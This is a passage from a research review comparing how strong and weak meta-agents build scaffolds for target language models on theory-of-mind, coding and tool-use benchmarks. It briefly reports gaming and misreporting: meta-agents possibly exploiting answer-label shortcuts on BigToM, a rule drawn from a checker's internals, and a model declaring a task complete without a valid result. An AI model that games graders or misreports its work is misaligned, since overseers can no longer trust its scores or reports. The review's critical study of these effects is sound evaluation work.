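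Each meta-agent in this comparison built six scaffolds. The variation in their scores gives the premium a margin of error of about 6 points, so the premium is clearly real. The 50% share is much less certain, since anything from about 35% to 65% would fit the data. The share was 59% when both models ran in Cursor and 41% when both ran in OpenAI's Codex tool.

The share also depends on the starting score, which looks too low. GPT-5.4-mini starts at 50.3% on BigToM, about what coin flips would score, and at 41.2% on MMToM-QA, which is worse than coin flips. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) gave the same model a different plain prompt in *UserHarness*, telling it to end with one line naming its choice. The model then scored 76.4% on BigToM, but only 35.0% on MMToM-QA. If their four scores were the starting point, the same-model share would be 43%. The premium would stay the same, because it compares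 two finished scaffolds. *HarnessOpt-Bench* reduces this problem by choosing target models that score in the middle of the range with the seed scaffold.

### Why the share runs from 96% to 1%

The average hides very different results on the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Own scaffolds | GPT-5.5's scaffolds | Same-model gain | Premium | Same-model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
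| BigToM | 50.3% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 47.8 | 1.9 | 96% |
| MMToM-QA | 41.2% | 61.9% | 84.2% | 20.7 | 22.3 | 48% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 64.9% | 80.3% | 8.0 | 15.4 | 34% |
| MuMA-ToM | 46.9% | 47.4% | 85.7% | 0.5 | 38.3 | 1% |

BigToM accounts for more than 60% of the same-model gain, and MuMA-ToM for about half of the premium. Without BigToM, the same-model share falls to 28%.

The Salesforce team attributes the contrast to how easily each task can be turned into rules. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues generated all of BigToM from one template (*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, 2023). In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk if she sees the swap and oat milk if she doesn't. A program that can tell whether the person saw the change can answer most of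 the questions.

MuMA-ToM requires more steps. In an example from *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), John asks Mary where the beer is. She sends him to the coffee table, and he finds the beer there. The question is where Mary was least likely to believe the beer was, assuming she was trying to hinder him. The answer is the coffee table, since she wouldn't have sent him where she thought the beer was. A program has to keep track of what Mary said, what John found, whether she meant to help, and whether the answer should be the most or the least likely option.

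This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because people have written good rules for MuMA-ToM. Qian, Liu and Ji built a version of their scaffold that uses no language model, and it scored 93.7%, well above the average with GPT-5.5's scaffolds. They had refined their rules on the test questions, though without looking at the answers, whereas each meta-agent had only about 45 MuMA-ToM examples. So the task can be turned into rules, but finding them from a few examples seems to take a skill that GPT-5.5 has and GPT-5.4-mini mostly lacks.

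The same program scored only 6.75% on BigToM, supposedly the easiest benchmark to turn into rules. That is far worse than guessing, so the program must usually have fallen back on a wrong default. The meta-agents may have had an easier method. Qian, Liu and Ji describe a shortcut that uses labels showing which option was written as the old belief and which as the new one, and they disabled it for their own tests. If the meta-agents' files contained those labels, a short program could have used them to choose answers without analyzing the stories.

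That would explain why GPT-5.4-mini's own scaffolds got all 1,200 questions right in five of six runs, while the human-designed scaffold reached 95.3%. The Salesforce team does not consider it cheating to exploit such regularities, because finding them is part of what a meta-agent should be able to do. That is reasonable for a contest between meta-agents, but the regularities make BigToM weak evidence that a model can teach itself to reason about beliefs.

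On the two middle benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini could design good scaffolds, but not reliably. Its best scored 83.1% on Hi-ToM and 82.3% on MMToM-QA, both close to GPT-5.5's averages. MuMA-ToM was the only benchmark where the two models' results didn't overlap, with GPT-5.4-mini's best score at 60.7% and GPT-5.5's worst at 61.2%.

Nearly all the scaffolds handle each benchmark separately, so the best parts of several could probably be combined. Taking the best of GPT-5.4-mini's six results on each benchmark gives an average of 81.5%. The same method gives GPT-5.5 an average of 92.7%, and the same-model share rises to about three quarters. These averages are upper limits because the winners are picked by their final test scores. A real search would have to pick them using the practice questions, and MMToM-QA has only about 30. Still, some of the premium probably comes from trying only once, and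 a weak meta-agent with a larger budget could recover it.

### What the better meta-agents did differently

The practice scores show roughly when GPT-5.5's advantage arose. On their first test, its scaffolds averaged about 9 points more than GPT-5.4-mini's. From the first test to the best one, GPT-5.5's scores rose by 28.3 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 15.9, so revision widened the gap by about 12 points. If GPT-5.5 had only written down what it already knew, its whole advantage would have appeared on the first test. But both models could read the practice questions and answers before writing anything, so the initial 9-point gap doesn't measure prior knowledge alone.

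Running more tests did not in itself lead to better scaffolds. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.7 tests per scaffold but ended up far behind GPT-5.5, which averaged 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 4.7.

The full ranking shows that a different meta-agent doesn't always bring a premium:

| Meta-agent | GPT-5.4-mini's average score | Difference from building for itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | +19.4 |
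| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 85.6% | +17.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | +13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | +12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 80.7% | +12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 79.3% | +11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low effort | 71.1% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.1% | 0 |
| Codex 5.3 | 67.5% | −0.6 |
| Grok 0.1 | 56.3% | −11.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini did better with its own scaffolds than with those designed by Codex 5.3 or Grok 0.1, although the difference for Codex is too small to mean anything. OpenAI makes its Codex models for programming, so skill at writing code may not be enough. Grok's scaffolds averaged 61.3% on BigToM, where every other meta-agent's reached at least 88%. The paper doesn't report how well most of these models answer the questions themselves, so we can't tell whether the more successful meta-agents understood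 the stories better or were more skilled at designing scaffolds.

The four Opus rows show the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Each increase in effort improved the results, most of all the one from low to medium, and the scaffolds roughly doubled in length from the lowest setting to the highest. All the other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, ran at their highest setting. The 3-point difference between Opus at low effort and GPT-5.4-mini at its highest is within the noise, so a stronger model at low effort may be no more useful than the weak model at its highest effort.

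Scaffold length alone doesn't explain the gains from effort. GPT-5.4-mini wrote some of the longest scaffolds in the experiment, including one with 1,596 lines of Python that scored 76.2%. Across runs, code size was only weakly correlated with score ($r \approx 0.22$).

### Did GPT-5.4-mini itself get any better?

The Salesforce team read the code of all 57 scaffolds built for GPT-5.4-mini and counted how many used each technique. Every scaffold ensured that a program could read the model's chosen option. Nearly all turned off randomness in the model's answers and used a different procedure for each benchmark. About four in five told the model to reason step by step, and the same number had special handling for negation or for questions about the least likely option.

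Only three scaffolds generated several answers and chose among them by vote. Extra attempts may have produced much of the gain in STOP, but they can't have played a large part here.

A little over half of the scaffolds, 31 of the 57, contained what the paper calls a deterministic solver. This is ordinary code that works out an answer by fixed rules, without calling GPT-5.4-mini. For a Hi-ToM story, such a program might record who is in each room, update their beliefs when an object moves, and look up the belief that the question asks about. Some scaffolds did almost everything this way:

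| Meta-agent | Questions answered by code or fixed rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 100% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (best run overall) | 86% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 87.0% |

In the first row, GPT-5.4-mini had no part in choosing the answers. A Python program that Opus wrote scored the 87.9%, and it would presumably score the same with any other model in GPT-5.4-mini's place. Opus transferred its own ability into code, so it makes little sense to call the result an improvement in GPT-5.4-mini, though the program does help anyone who needs the questions answered cheaply.

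This is stronger transfer than ADAS could achieve on science questions, because a short program can easily contain one rule that covers 1,200 questions made from the same template.

The same doubt applies to the gain when GPT-5.4-mini was its own meta-agent. In the run that scored 74.9%, it wrote code that answered three quarters of the questions in its place. It was better at programming this task than at reading the stories. This is self-improvement in that no stronger model helped, but much of the improvement is again in the program.

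Scaffolds that answered more questions in code tended to score higher ($r = 0.72$), partly because GPT-5.5 both used more code and wrote better code. Having a deterministic solver was associated with a difference of only 2.6 points, compared with 9.0 for handling negation and "least likely" questions. A scaffold can also do very well while leaving more than half of the questions to the model, as Sonnet's 87.0% shows. In those cases, GPT-5.4-mini itself correctly answers questions it used to get wrong, because the scaffold gives it a clearer or narrower problem.

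The human-designed scaffold from Qian, Liu and Ji works on a similar principle and scored 93.9% with GPT-5.4-mini on the same four benchmarks. It records what each character has seen and believes, and updates a character's beliefs only when that character observes a change or hears a message. The model helps translate the story into this record and checks the result, but the scaffold limits the model's ability to override the rules. Giving models that ability lowered the scores because many of the conclusions they rejected were correct.

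GPT-5.5's scaffolds achieved 86% of the human-designed scaffold's gain, and GPT-5.4-mini's own scaffolds achieved 43%. People still did better than the best meta-agent, but they had studied far more of the questions.

Replacing the model in a finished scaffold is a good way to see how much the model contributes. Over five benchmarks, the human-designed scaffold scored 92.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 95.9% with Claude Opus. On Hi-ToM, it scored 86.4% with no model and 87.1% with Qwen3-32B. When the choice of model makes so little difference, the score mainly measures the scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* reports no such test for the scaffolds its meta-agents wrote.

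### Smaller gains for a stronger target

The Salesforce team also had five of the meta-agents build scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% with the plain prompt. These scaffolds raised its score by an average of 11.0 points, while scaffolds from the same five meta-agents raised GPT-5.4-mini's by 26.2. The team concludes that scaffolds mainly recover ability that a model has but fails to use, so they help most where there are many errors to correct.

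Across benchmarks, the gain correlated with the room for improvement ($r = 0.75$), partly because both quantities subtract the same starting score, so a low starting score makes both larger. If code answers all the questions, the final score doesn't depend on the model, and the weaker model must gain more because it started lower.

The extra gain from a stronger meta-agent was smaller for Gemini too. Gemini's own scaffolds raised it to 87.2%, and those of Opus at extra-high effort, the best meta-agent for this target, raised it to 92.3%. Gemini's scaffolds therefore achieved about 69% of the gain that Opus's did. With only three scaffolds from each, the 5-point difference could be luck. The best single scaffold for Gemini, which scored 93.9%, was one it wrote itself.

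A strong meta-agent could also make a model perform worse. Gemini scored 98% on MuMA-ToM with a plain prompt but averaged about 91% with GPT-5.5's scaffolds. Rules that were better than GPT-5.4-mini's own judgement were worse than Gemini's judgement.

*Reinforcement Building* (2026) also found that a scaffold should suit the model that uses it. On software security tasks, a scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of a weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, by 24.5 points, which the paper attributes to general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. But a scaffold built for Gemma raised it by 32.2 points, and the Muse-Glimmer scaffold lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points. These results compare the models that the scaffolds were built for, not the models that wrote them, but they suggest that a stronger model's procedures don't replace evidence from the target agent's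 own runs.

### Written skills compared with fine-tuning

If a scaffold can pass on a stronger model's ability, we should be able to compare it with ordinary distillation. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a simulated market based on real trading data. In each episode, a model makes three trading decisions over 24 market steps. The large model Qwen3.8-Max traded and turned its experience into skills, which are written instructions for later episodes. In one draft from a similar run, the instruction was to trade towards an asset's estimated value whenever the expected gain after costs exceeded 0.05%.

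The researchers gave the finished skills to three smaller models whose weights stayed fixed. Separately, they fine-tuned the same three models on records of Qwen3.8-Max's decisions. They used two methods of writing skills. SkillOpt makes small edits to one document and keeps those that raise the average score on past cases. SkillBoost, the team's own method, drafts several alternatives and also rejects any that do worse on too many past cases. The table shows each model's gain over its own unaided score, in what appear to be percentage points of trading return after penalties:

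| Model receiving help | Fine-tuning | SkillBoost skills | SkillOpt skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | +2.19 | +1.96 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.14 | +0.27 | +0.19 |

For the largest of the three models, the SkillBoost skills did nearly as well as fine-tuning. The differences for the two smaller models are probably too small to interpret. The paper gives no margins of error for this comparison, and its results vary widely elsewhere. In one test, SkillOpt gained 5.6 points when it learned from five episodes in their original order and lost 3.9 when it learned from the same five in reverse.

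The smaller models gained least here, whereas the weaker target gained most on the theory-of-mind questions. This is probably because these skills are only advice. The model receiving them still has to read the market and decide what to trade, which no program can do for it. Fine-tuning barely helped the two smaller models either, so they may be limited in what they can learn or carry out, however they are taught.

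Skills and fine-tuning can also work together. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold developed around a weaker Qwen model raised the model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.6% in the same scaffold. The researchers then used the stronger model to train the weaker one, to close some of this 15.6-point gap. According to the paper's subtitle, plain imitation failed, but correcting the weaker model's own attempts helped.

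Lin, Liu and colleagues show that text can sometimes pass on about as much of a strong model's ability as training does. They did not have the three smaller models write their own skills, so we don't know how much of its 1.96-point gain Qwen3.8-27B could have achieved without Qwen3.8-Max.

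## Can a much weaker meta-agent do as well?

On the theory-of-mind questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 19 points higher with GPT-5.5's scaffolds than with its own. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin and colleagues found almost no such advantage for stronger meta-agents. They tried seven models as meta-agents for the same three target agents, and the edits of the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, helped nearly as much on average as those of Claude Opus 4.6. If that is right, most of the gain in their experiment can't come from a stronger model's knowledge. The evidence is good on one of their three benchmarks, but on another it suggests the opposite.

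### How the experiment worked

SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 GitHub issues that the Darwin Gödel Machine also used. MCP-Atlas has 500 requests, each of which takes three to six calls to outside services such as calendars and databases. The agent has to find the right tools among 220. SkillsBench has 86 tasks from 11 fields, including data analysis and audio production.

In each round, the target agent attempts a batch of tasks. The meta-agent then receives the logs, outputs, scores and the grader's feedback, and edits the scaffold for the next batch. On SWE-bench and SkillsBench, it can edit only skills, written procedures that the target agent can load while it works. On MCP-Atlas, it can also rewrite the system prompt and add notes to a memory file. It can never change the tools. The loop applies each update without testing it against alternatives, so a harmful edit stays until the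 meta-agent removes it.

Lin and colleagues measure two abilities separately. With $\Delta(f,e)$ for the gain of target model $f$ when meta-agent $e$ writes the edits, as before, they define

$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{f \in F} \Delta(f,e), \qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f) = \max_{e \in F} \Delta(f,e),$$

where $F$ contains Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. A meta-agent's result is its mean gain over these three target agents, and a target agent's result is the best gain it gets from these three meta-agents.

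The table shows the mean gain from each meta-agent in percentage points:

| Meta-agent | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
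| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

On each benchmark, the best and worst meta-agents are at most 3.1 points apart, and no model leads on all three. Qwen3-32B solves only 3.6% of the SWE-bench tasks by itself, but its edits raised Opus from 74.2% to 76.2% and Qwen3-235B from 20.7% to 39.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to write useful edits is "flat in base capability", and they advise developers to spend their money on the target agent.

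### The same skill from a small model and a large one

The paper's main example is flink-query, a SkillsBench task that involves processing a stream of events in the software Flink. Opus had left out the filter for FINISH events, but it solved the task when given a skill from either Qwen3.5-9B or itself.

Both skills list the same five steps: filter the SUBMIT events, filter the FINISH events, count each SUBMIT separately, output the job's identifier with its count, and group events into sessions using a ten-minute gap. They differ only in how to program the sessions: Qwen's version handles them by hand in batches, while Opus's uses one of Flink's general-purpose functions for processing streams.

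These steps are so specific that both meta-agents must have known about this task. Under the protocol, though, a meta-agent sees a task only after the target agent's scored attempt at it. Perhaps the comparison used a later attempt, and both models had already read the log of a failed attempt and the grader's comments on it. With that information, a model may not need to be very capable to work out which filter was missing.

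### Same-model gains and premiums

We can use the full results to separate the same-model gain from the stronger-model premium for Qwen3-235B and Sonnet. The next table shows how many points each target agent gained or lost, depending on which model wrote the edits.

| Benchmark | Target agent | Its own model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B | +19.3 | +17.3 | +18.1 |
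| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.4 | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.2 | same run | +2.2 |
| MCP-Atlas | Qwen3-235B | −0.7 | +4.3 | −0.1 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.0 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.4 | same run | +1.6 |
| SkillsBench | Qwen3-235B | +1.1 | −1.2 | +3.4 |
| SkillsBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.2 | +3.5 | +7.0 |
| SkillsBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | +4.6 | same run | +1.1 |

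Qwen3-235B nearly doubled its SWE-bench score with its own edits and did slightly worse with Opus's, so the largest gain in the experiment included no premium. On MCP-Atlas, Qwen3-235B's own edits didn't help, so the whole gain was premium.

None of the seven meta-agents is stronger than Opus, so a stronger model's knowledge can't explain the gains when Opus is the target agent. All seven raised its score on all three benchmarks, and Haiku's edits did at least as well as Opus's own on each. A baseline that was low by chance could explain some of this, though, because all seven gains on a benchmark are measured from the same score without edits.

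The SkillsBench numbers are the least reliable. Lin and colleagues describe them as averages over five trials, but every one equals a whole number of tasks out of 86, so they look like single runs. If so, Qwen3.5-9B's gain of 3.8 points as a meta-agent, against 2.3 for Opus, amounts to ten extra tasks solved against six, each out of 258 attempts. Six of Qwen's ten came with Sonnet as the target agent. Sonnet's score varied more across meta-agents than any other target's, from 22.1% to 31.4%, and three of the seven meta-agents left it worse off than it was without edits. Qwen3.5-9B was the best meta-agent for Sonnet but the worst when the target was Opus. Some models may work better together than others, but chance could also explain the difference.

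Haiku, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B served in both roles, but none of them wrote edits for itself. We therefore don't know how much they would gain from their own edits, even though developers would most want to improve weaker models like these.

### Which target agents benefit

The choice of target agent made a much larger difference. The next table shows the best gains, in points, that each target agent got from any of the three meta-agents. The last two columns show how often the target agent loaded at least one skill on SkillsBench, and how often it followed a skill once loaded.

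| Target agent | SWE-bench score without edits | Best gain, SWE-bench | Best gain, MCP-Atlas | Best gain, SkillsBench | Loaded a skill | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 | 79% | 60% |
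| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 96% | 76% |

On SWE-bench and MCP-Atlas, mid-strength models gained most. Strong models had fewer failures left to fix, at least on SWE-bench. Qwen3-32B failed almost every task, so it had plenty left to fix, but it still gained little. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model often not loading relevant skills and often not following the ones it did load. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts in which a model both loaded and followed a skill, which was under 4% for Qwen3-32B and over 70% for Opus.

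On a 3D graphics task, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but sent the request to load it in the same message as its analysis and plan. The system accepts only one kind of action at a time, so it rejected the message and the skill never loaded. On another task, turning essays into an audiobook, the model did load a skill, which listed several text-to-speech methods to try in order. The first step failed because a file was missing. Qwen3-32B never tried the alternatives, and by turn 10 it had declared the task complete without producing a valid result.

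Weaker models also followed a skill less closely as they worked. Sonnet, without seeing the models' names, rated each attempt from 0 to 1 on how closely it followed the loaded skill. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

This explanation is plausible, but the rates don't fully fit the scores. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus, despite hardly using the skills. Opus passed only 17.7% of the attempts in which it loaded a skill, which would put its overall score at 21% at most. Its reported scores with edits are at least 26.7%, so the rates must come from different attempts than the scores or use a stricter definition of passing.

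The loading problem also comes partly from the scaffold. A few lines of code could put the relevant skill straight into the prompt, or accept a load request that arrives with other text. The meta-agents weren't allowed to write that code, so a weak target agent could fail to benefit from a good edit because of a problem that a change to the scaffold might have fixed.

### How far the result goes

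Lin and colleagues note that a spread of 3.1 points is small beside the 36 points that separate Opus from Qwen3-235B on MCP-Atlas before any edits. This supports their advice about where to spend money. But to judge whether stronger meta-agents produce larger gains, the spread should be compared with the gains themselves. On MCP-Atlas these ran from 0.6 to 3.6 points, so the best meta-agent helped six times as much as the worst.

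Other results also suggest that a meta-agent's strength matters on MCP-Atlas. Opus, Sonnet, Haiku, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B rank in the same order as meta-agents as they do when solving the tasks themselves. Qwen3-32B is an exception, since it scores lowest on the tasks but its edits are as useful as Haiku's. All six target agents did better with Opus's edits than with Qwen3-235B's, by 1.4 to 5.9 points, whereas none of the six did better with Opus's edits on SWE-bench.

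The choice of target agents probably hides some differences between meta-agents. Opus and Sonnet gained little on SWE-bench whichever meta-agent wrote the edits, so more than three quarters of each meta-agent's average gain there comes from Qwen3-235B as the target. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-235B followed only about a third of the skills it loaded, so a meta-agent's better instructions would often go unused. Haiku gained most on SkillsBench but wasn't among the three target agents compared here. It scored 15.1% with edits by Qwen3-235B, 18.6% with Sonnet's and 20.9% with Opus's. These scores rise with the meta-agent's strength, though the lowest and highest differ by only five tasks. Averaging over the whole run, including the early batches, narrows the differences further.

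The limits on what the meta-agents could edit may matter most. GPT-5.5's best scaffolds for the theory-of-mind questions were mainly programs that worked out the answers, and a meta-agent that can edit only a folder of skills has much less scope to write such programs. Opus stood out only on MCP-Atlas, where the meta-agents could also edit the prompt and memory. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let meta-agents edit all of the scaffold's code. In single runs, the gains on held-out tasks ranged from 6.2 points with Gemma-4-31B as the meta-agent to 16.6 points with GPT-5.6 Sol.

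The grader's feedback could have helped weaker meta-agents keep up, because it includes some of the diagnosis. A-EVO Lab, which hosts the code for Lin and colleagues' experiment, varied the feedback in a small test described in *The model is not the bottleneck. The harness is*. On 13 hard SWE-bench tasks, the agent solved 4 when the meta-agent saw only the logs, and 8 when the meta-agent also saw the score, the type of failure and the names of the edited files. Adding the names of the failing tests brought the number down to 4, and adding the full patches reduced it to 2.

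A-EVO Lab thinks the patches led the meta-agent to repair the last attempt instead of looking for a general lesson. With 13 tasks, the difference between 8 and 4 could easily be luck. Still, a short statement of the kind of failure seems useful, because a weak meta-agent then doesn't have to work it out from a long log. Lin and colleagues didn't test the seven models without such feedback.

Any meta-agent that has to rely on the logs may be unable to find some useful edits. On a SkillsBench task about factory scheduling, a human-written skill succeeded where an automatically written one failed, because it included a rule never to start an operation earlier than in the baseline schedule. According to A-EVO Lab, this rule comes from how the checker works and isn't in the task description. A stronger model would have no advantage here unless it could inspect or probe the checker, so cases like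 this make strong and weak meta-agents look alike.

So the SWE-bench result is good evidence that small models can write helpful procedures from graded logs, but it doesn't show how well they can redesign the program around the target agent.

### Training a small model to design scaffolds

In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a small meta-agent, the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write scaffolds for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5.

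Each scaffold is a Python function, much as in ADAS. In each of ten rounds, the 7B model writes a short analysis and a new function. If the code crashes on a trial question, the model has up to three attempts to fix it. It then receives the function's accuracy on one set of validation questions and, unlike Hu and colleagues' meta-agent, examples of wrong answers from another set.

To collect training data, Nie and colleagues had the meta-agent write five candidates in each round and continued from the best one. They kept the others as well, which gave them 212 short sequences of attempts from five benchmarks. A candidate earned a reward of 1 if it beat every earlier scaffold, 0.5 if it beat only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. The training then makes the model more likely to write what had earned a high reward:

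$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t e^{\,r_t/\tau}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is what the meta-agent had seen, $a_t$ is the analysis and code it wrote, $r_t$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that it writes $a_t$. The paper has a plus sign between the two factors. This is presumably a mistake, because the reward would then have no effect on training. With $\tau = 0.4$, a record-breaking scaffold counts about 12 times as much as a failure, and one that only beats its predecessor counts 3.5 times as much as a failure.

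Training the meta-agent took about one GPU hour, and collecting the data cost $10 to $20 per benchmark in calls to GPT-4o-mini. Once the meta-agent was trained, designing and testing a scaffold for HumanEval cost $0.90, compared with $1.30 for AFlow and $20.90 for ADAS, which both used GPT-4o as the meta-agent.

The next table gives GPT-4o-mini's test scores, averaged over three runs. The first five benchmarks supplied the training data, and the other two were new to the meta-agent. GSM Hard has school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, MBPP has short programming exercises, and MMLU Pro has harder MMLU-style questions.

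| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | ADAS | AFlow | Untrained 7B meta-agent | Trained 7B meta-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.5 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| MBPP | 72.4 | 74.0 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| GSM Hard | 39.5 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH | 56.9 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (new) | 36.7 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
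| HumanEval (new) | 88.8 | 90.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Average | 61.3 | 64.1 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 74.3 |

Ordinary distillation can't explain these gains, because the meta-agent is the weaker model. The training data didn't come from a stronger model either, since the 7B model wrote all the candidates itself. GPT-4o-mini contributed only its answers, which determined the rewards.

Even without training, the small model accounted for about 60% of the average gain over chain-of-thought. It also beat ADAS on every benchmark and AFlow on all but GPQA. This doesn't prove that a 7B model designs better scaffolds than GPT-4o, because the three methods give the meta-agent different information and building blocks. ADAS is also fairly easy to beat. Nie and colleagues found, as El and colleagues did, that its step-by-step search on MGSM did no better than 30 independent proposals.

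Human-written tools also helped. On MBPP, the scaffold calls a function the researchers wrote, which runs each program on example tests and returns an updated version of the program. This function may be why the untrained meta-agent already did so well there.

Training added another 5 points on average, nearly half of it from GSM Hard. The trained meta-agent's scaffold for that benchmark has GPT-4o-mini write five short programs, runs them and returns the most common answer, so the computer does the arithmetic. The meta-agent probably learned from training that this approach works with GPT-4o-mini, and how to implement it without errors. It is a 7B model trained on code, so it had surely learned earlier that programs can do arithmetic.

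When Nie and colleagues trained the 7B model to imitate the same data without weighting by reward, the average score was 67.7, slightly lower than with no training. The reward-trained model beat GPT-4o in the same framework on MGSM and on GSM8K, a benchmark it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o had no such training, so this shows that training in scaffold design can outweigh general ability. It doesn't show that a small model would be the better designer if both were trained.

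The scaffolds designed for GPT-4o-mini also helped stronger models. On MBPP, GPT-4o rose from 75.9% to 90.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 77.7% to 89.8%. On GSM Hard, they reached 77.6% and 78.2%, hardly more than GPT-4o-mini's 76.6%, which suggests that the scaffold rather than the model limits performance on that benchmark.

Extra computation contributes to some of these results. The MMLU Pro scaffold collects up to 15 answers from three simulated experts, has the model revise each one, and takes a vote, generating up to 30 answers per question. A simple vote over five answers scored 58.0 on that benchmark, so extra attempts probably don't explain the whole rise to 64.8. The paper doesn't test the target model, GPT-4o-mini, as the designer of its own scaffold, so we can't tell whether the small meta-agent did better or worse than GPT-4o-mini would have.

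### A scaffold shaped by a weaker model's failures

*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* seems at first to be another case of a weak model helping a strong one. Salesforce researchers evolved scaffolds for seven office and programming tasks using only runs from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the same scaffolds, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Qwen on all seven tasks and scored 93.6%, up from 84.4% with the seed scaffolds.

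However, Gemini was also the meta-agent. It wrote the edits in response to Qwen's failures, so its 9.2-point gain came from its own work, like GPT-4o's gain from the ARC scaffolds it had written with GPT-3.5 as the target agent. The result also shows that a weaker model's mistakes can expose problems that hold back a stronger one. Two thirds of Gemini's gain came from a single task, finding products that were low in stock, where its score rose from 51.7% to 94.4%. The seed scaffold had no tool for listing the whole catalogue, and the edits added one. Scaffolds don't always transfer this well between models, as *Reinforcement Building* found with GPT-OSS-120B.

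As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the stronger model, here Gemini, followed instructions more reliably. Both models used the new tools and conventions in more than 90% of their attempts, but Gemini used the written recipes for multi-step calculations in 94% and Qwen in only 31%.

The Salesforce team then trained Qwen on Gemini's successful runs, which is standard distillation. With the seed scaffolds, this training raised Qwen's score from 29.2% to 35.5%, a gain of 6.3 points, compared with 48.8 points from the scaffolds Gemini wrote. With the evolved scaffolds, the same training lowered Qwen's score from 78.0% to 63.1%, with declines on every task.

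Qwen still used the scaffold, and now applied its calculation recipes in 76% of attempts, but planning errors rose from 1% of its failures to 15%. On one payroll task, it wrote the correct result, then displayed the same file 29 times without ever submitting it. The researchers think Qwen had learned to plan like Gemini without the ability to carry out such plans, and that this way of planning didn't suit a scaffold built around how Qwen used to work.

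The damage was avoided by a gentler method, in which Gemini rewrote only the step where each failed attempt went wrong and Qwen trained mostly on those corrected attempts. Qwen's score reached 79.7%, only 1.7 points above the untrained model's and barely outside the variation between runs. For this pair of models, nearly everything Gemini passed on went through the scaffold. It is less clear whether Qwen needed Gemini to edit the scaffold, because many of the edits recorded facts about the environment that were visible in the logs, such as which upload tool to call, and Qwen was never tried as the meta-agent.

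## What do the edits contain, and does it take a stronger model to write them?

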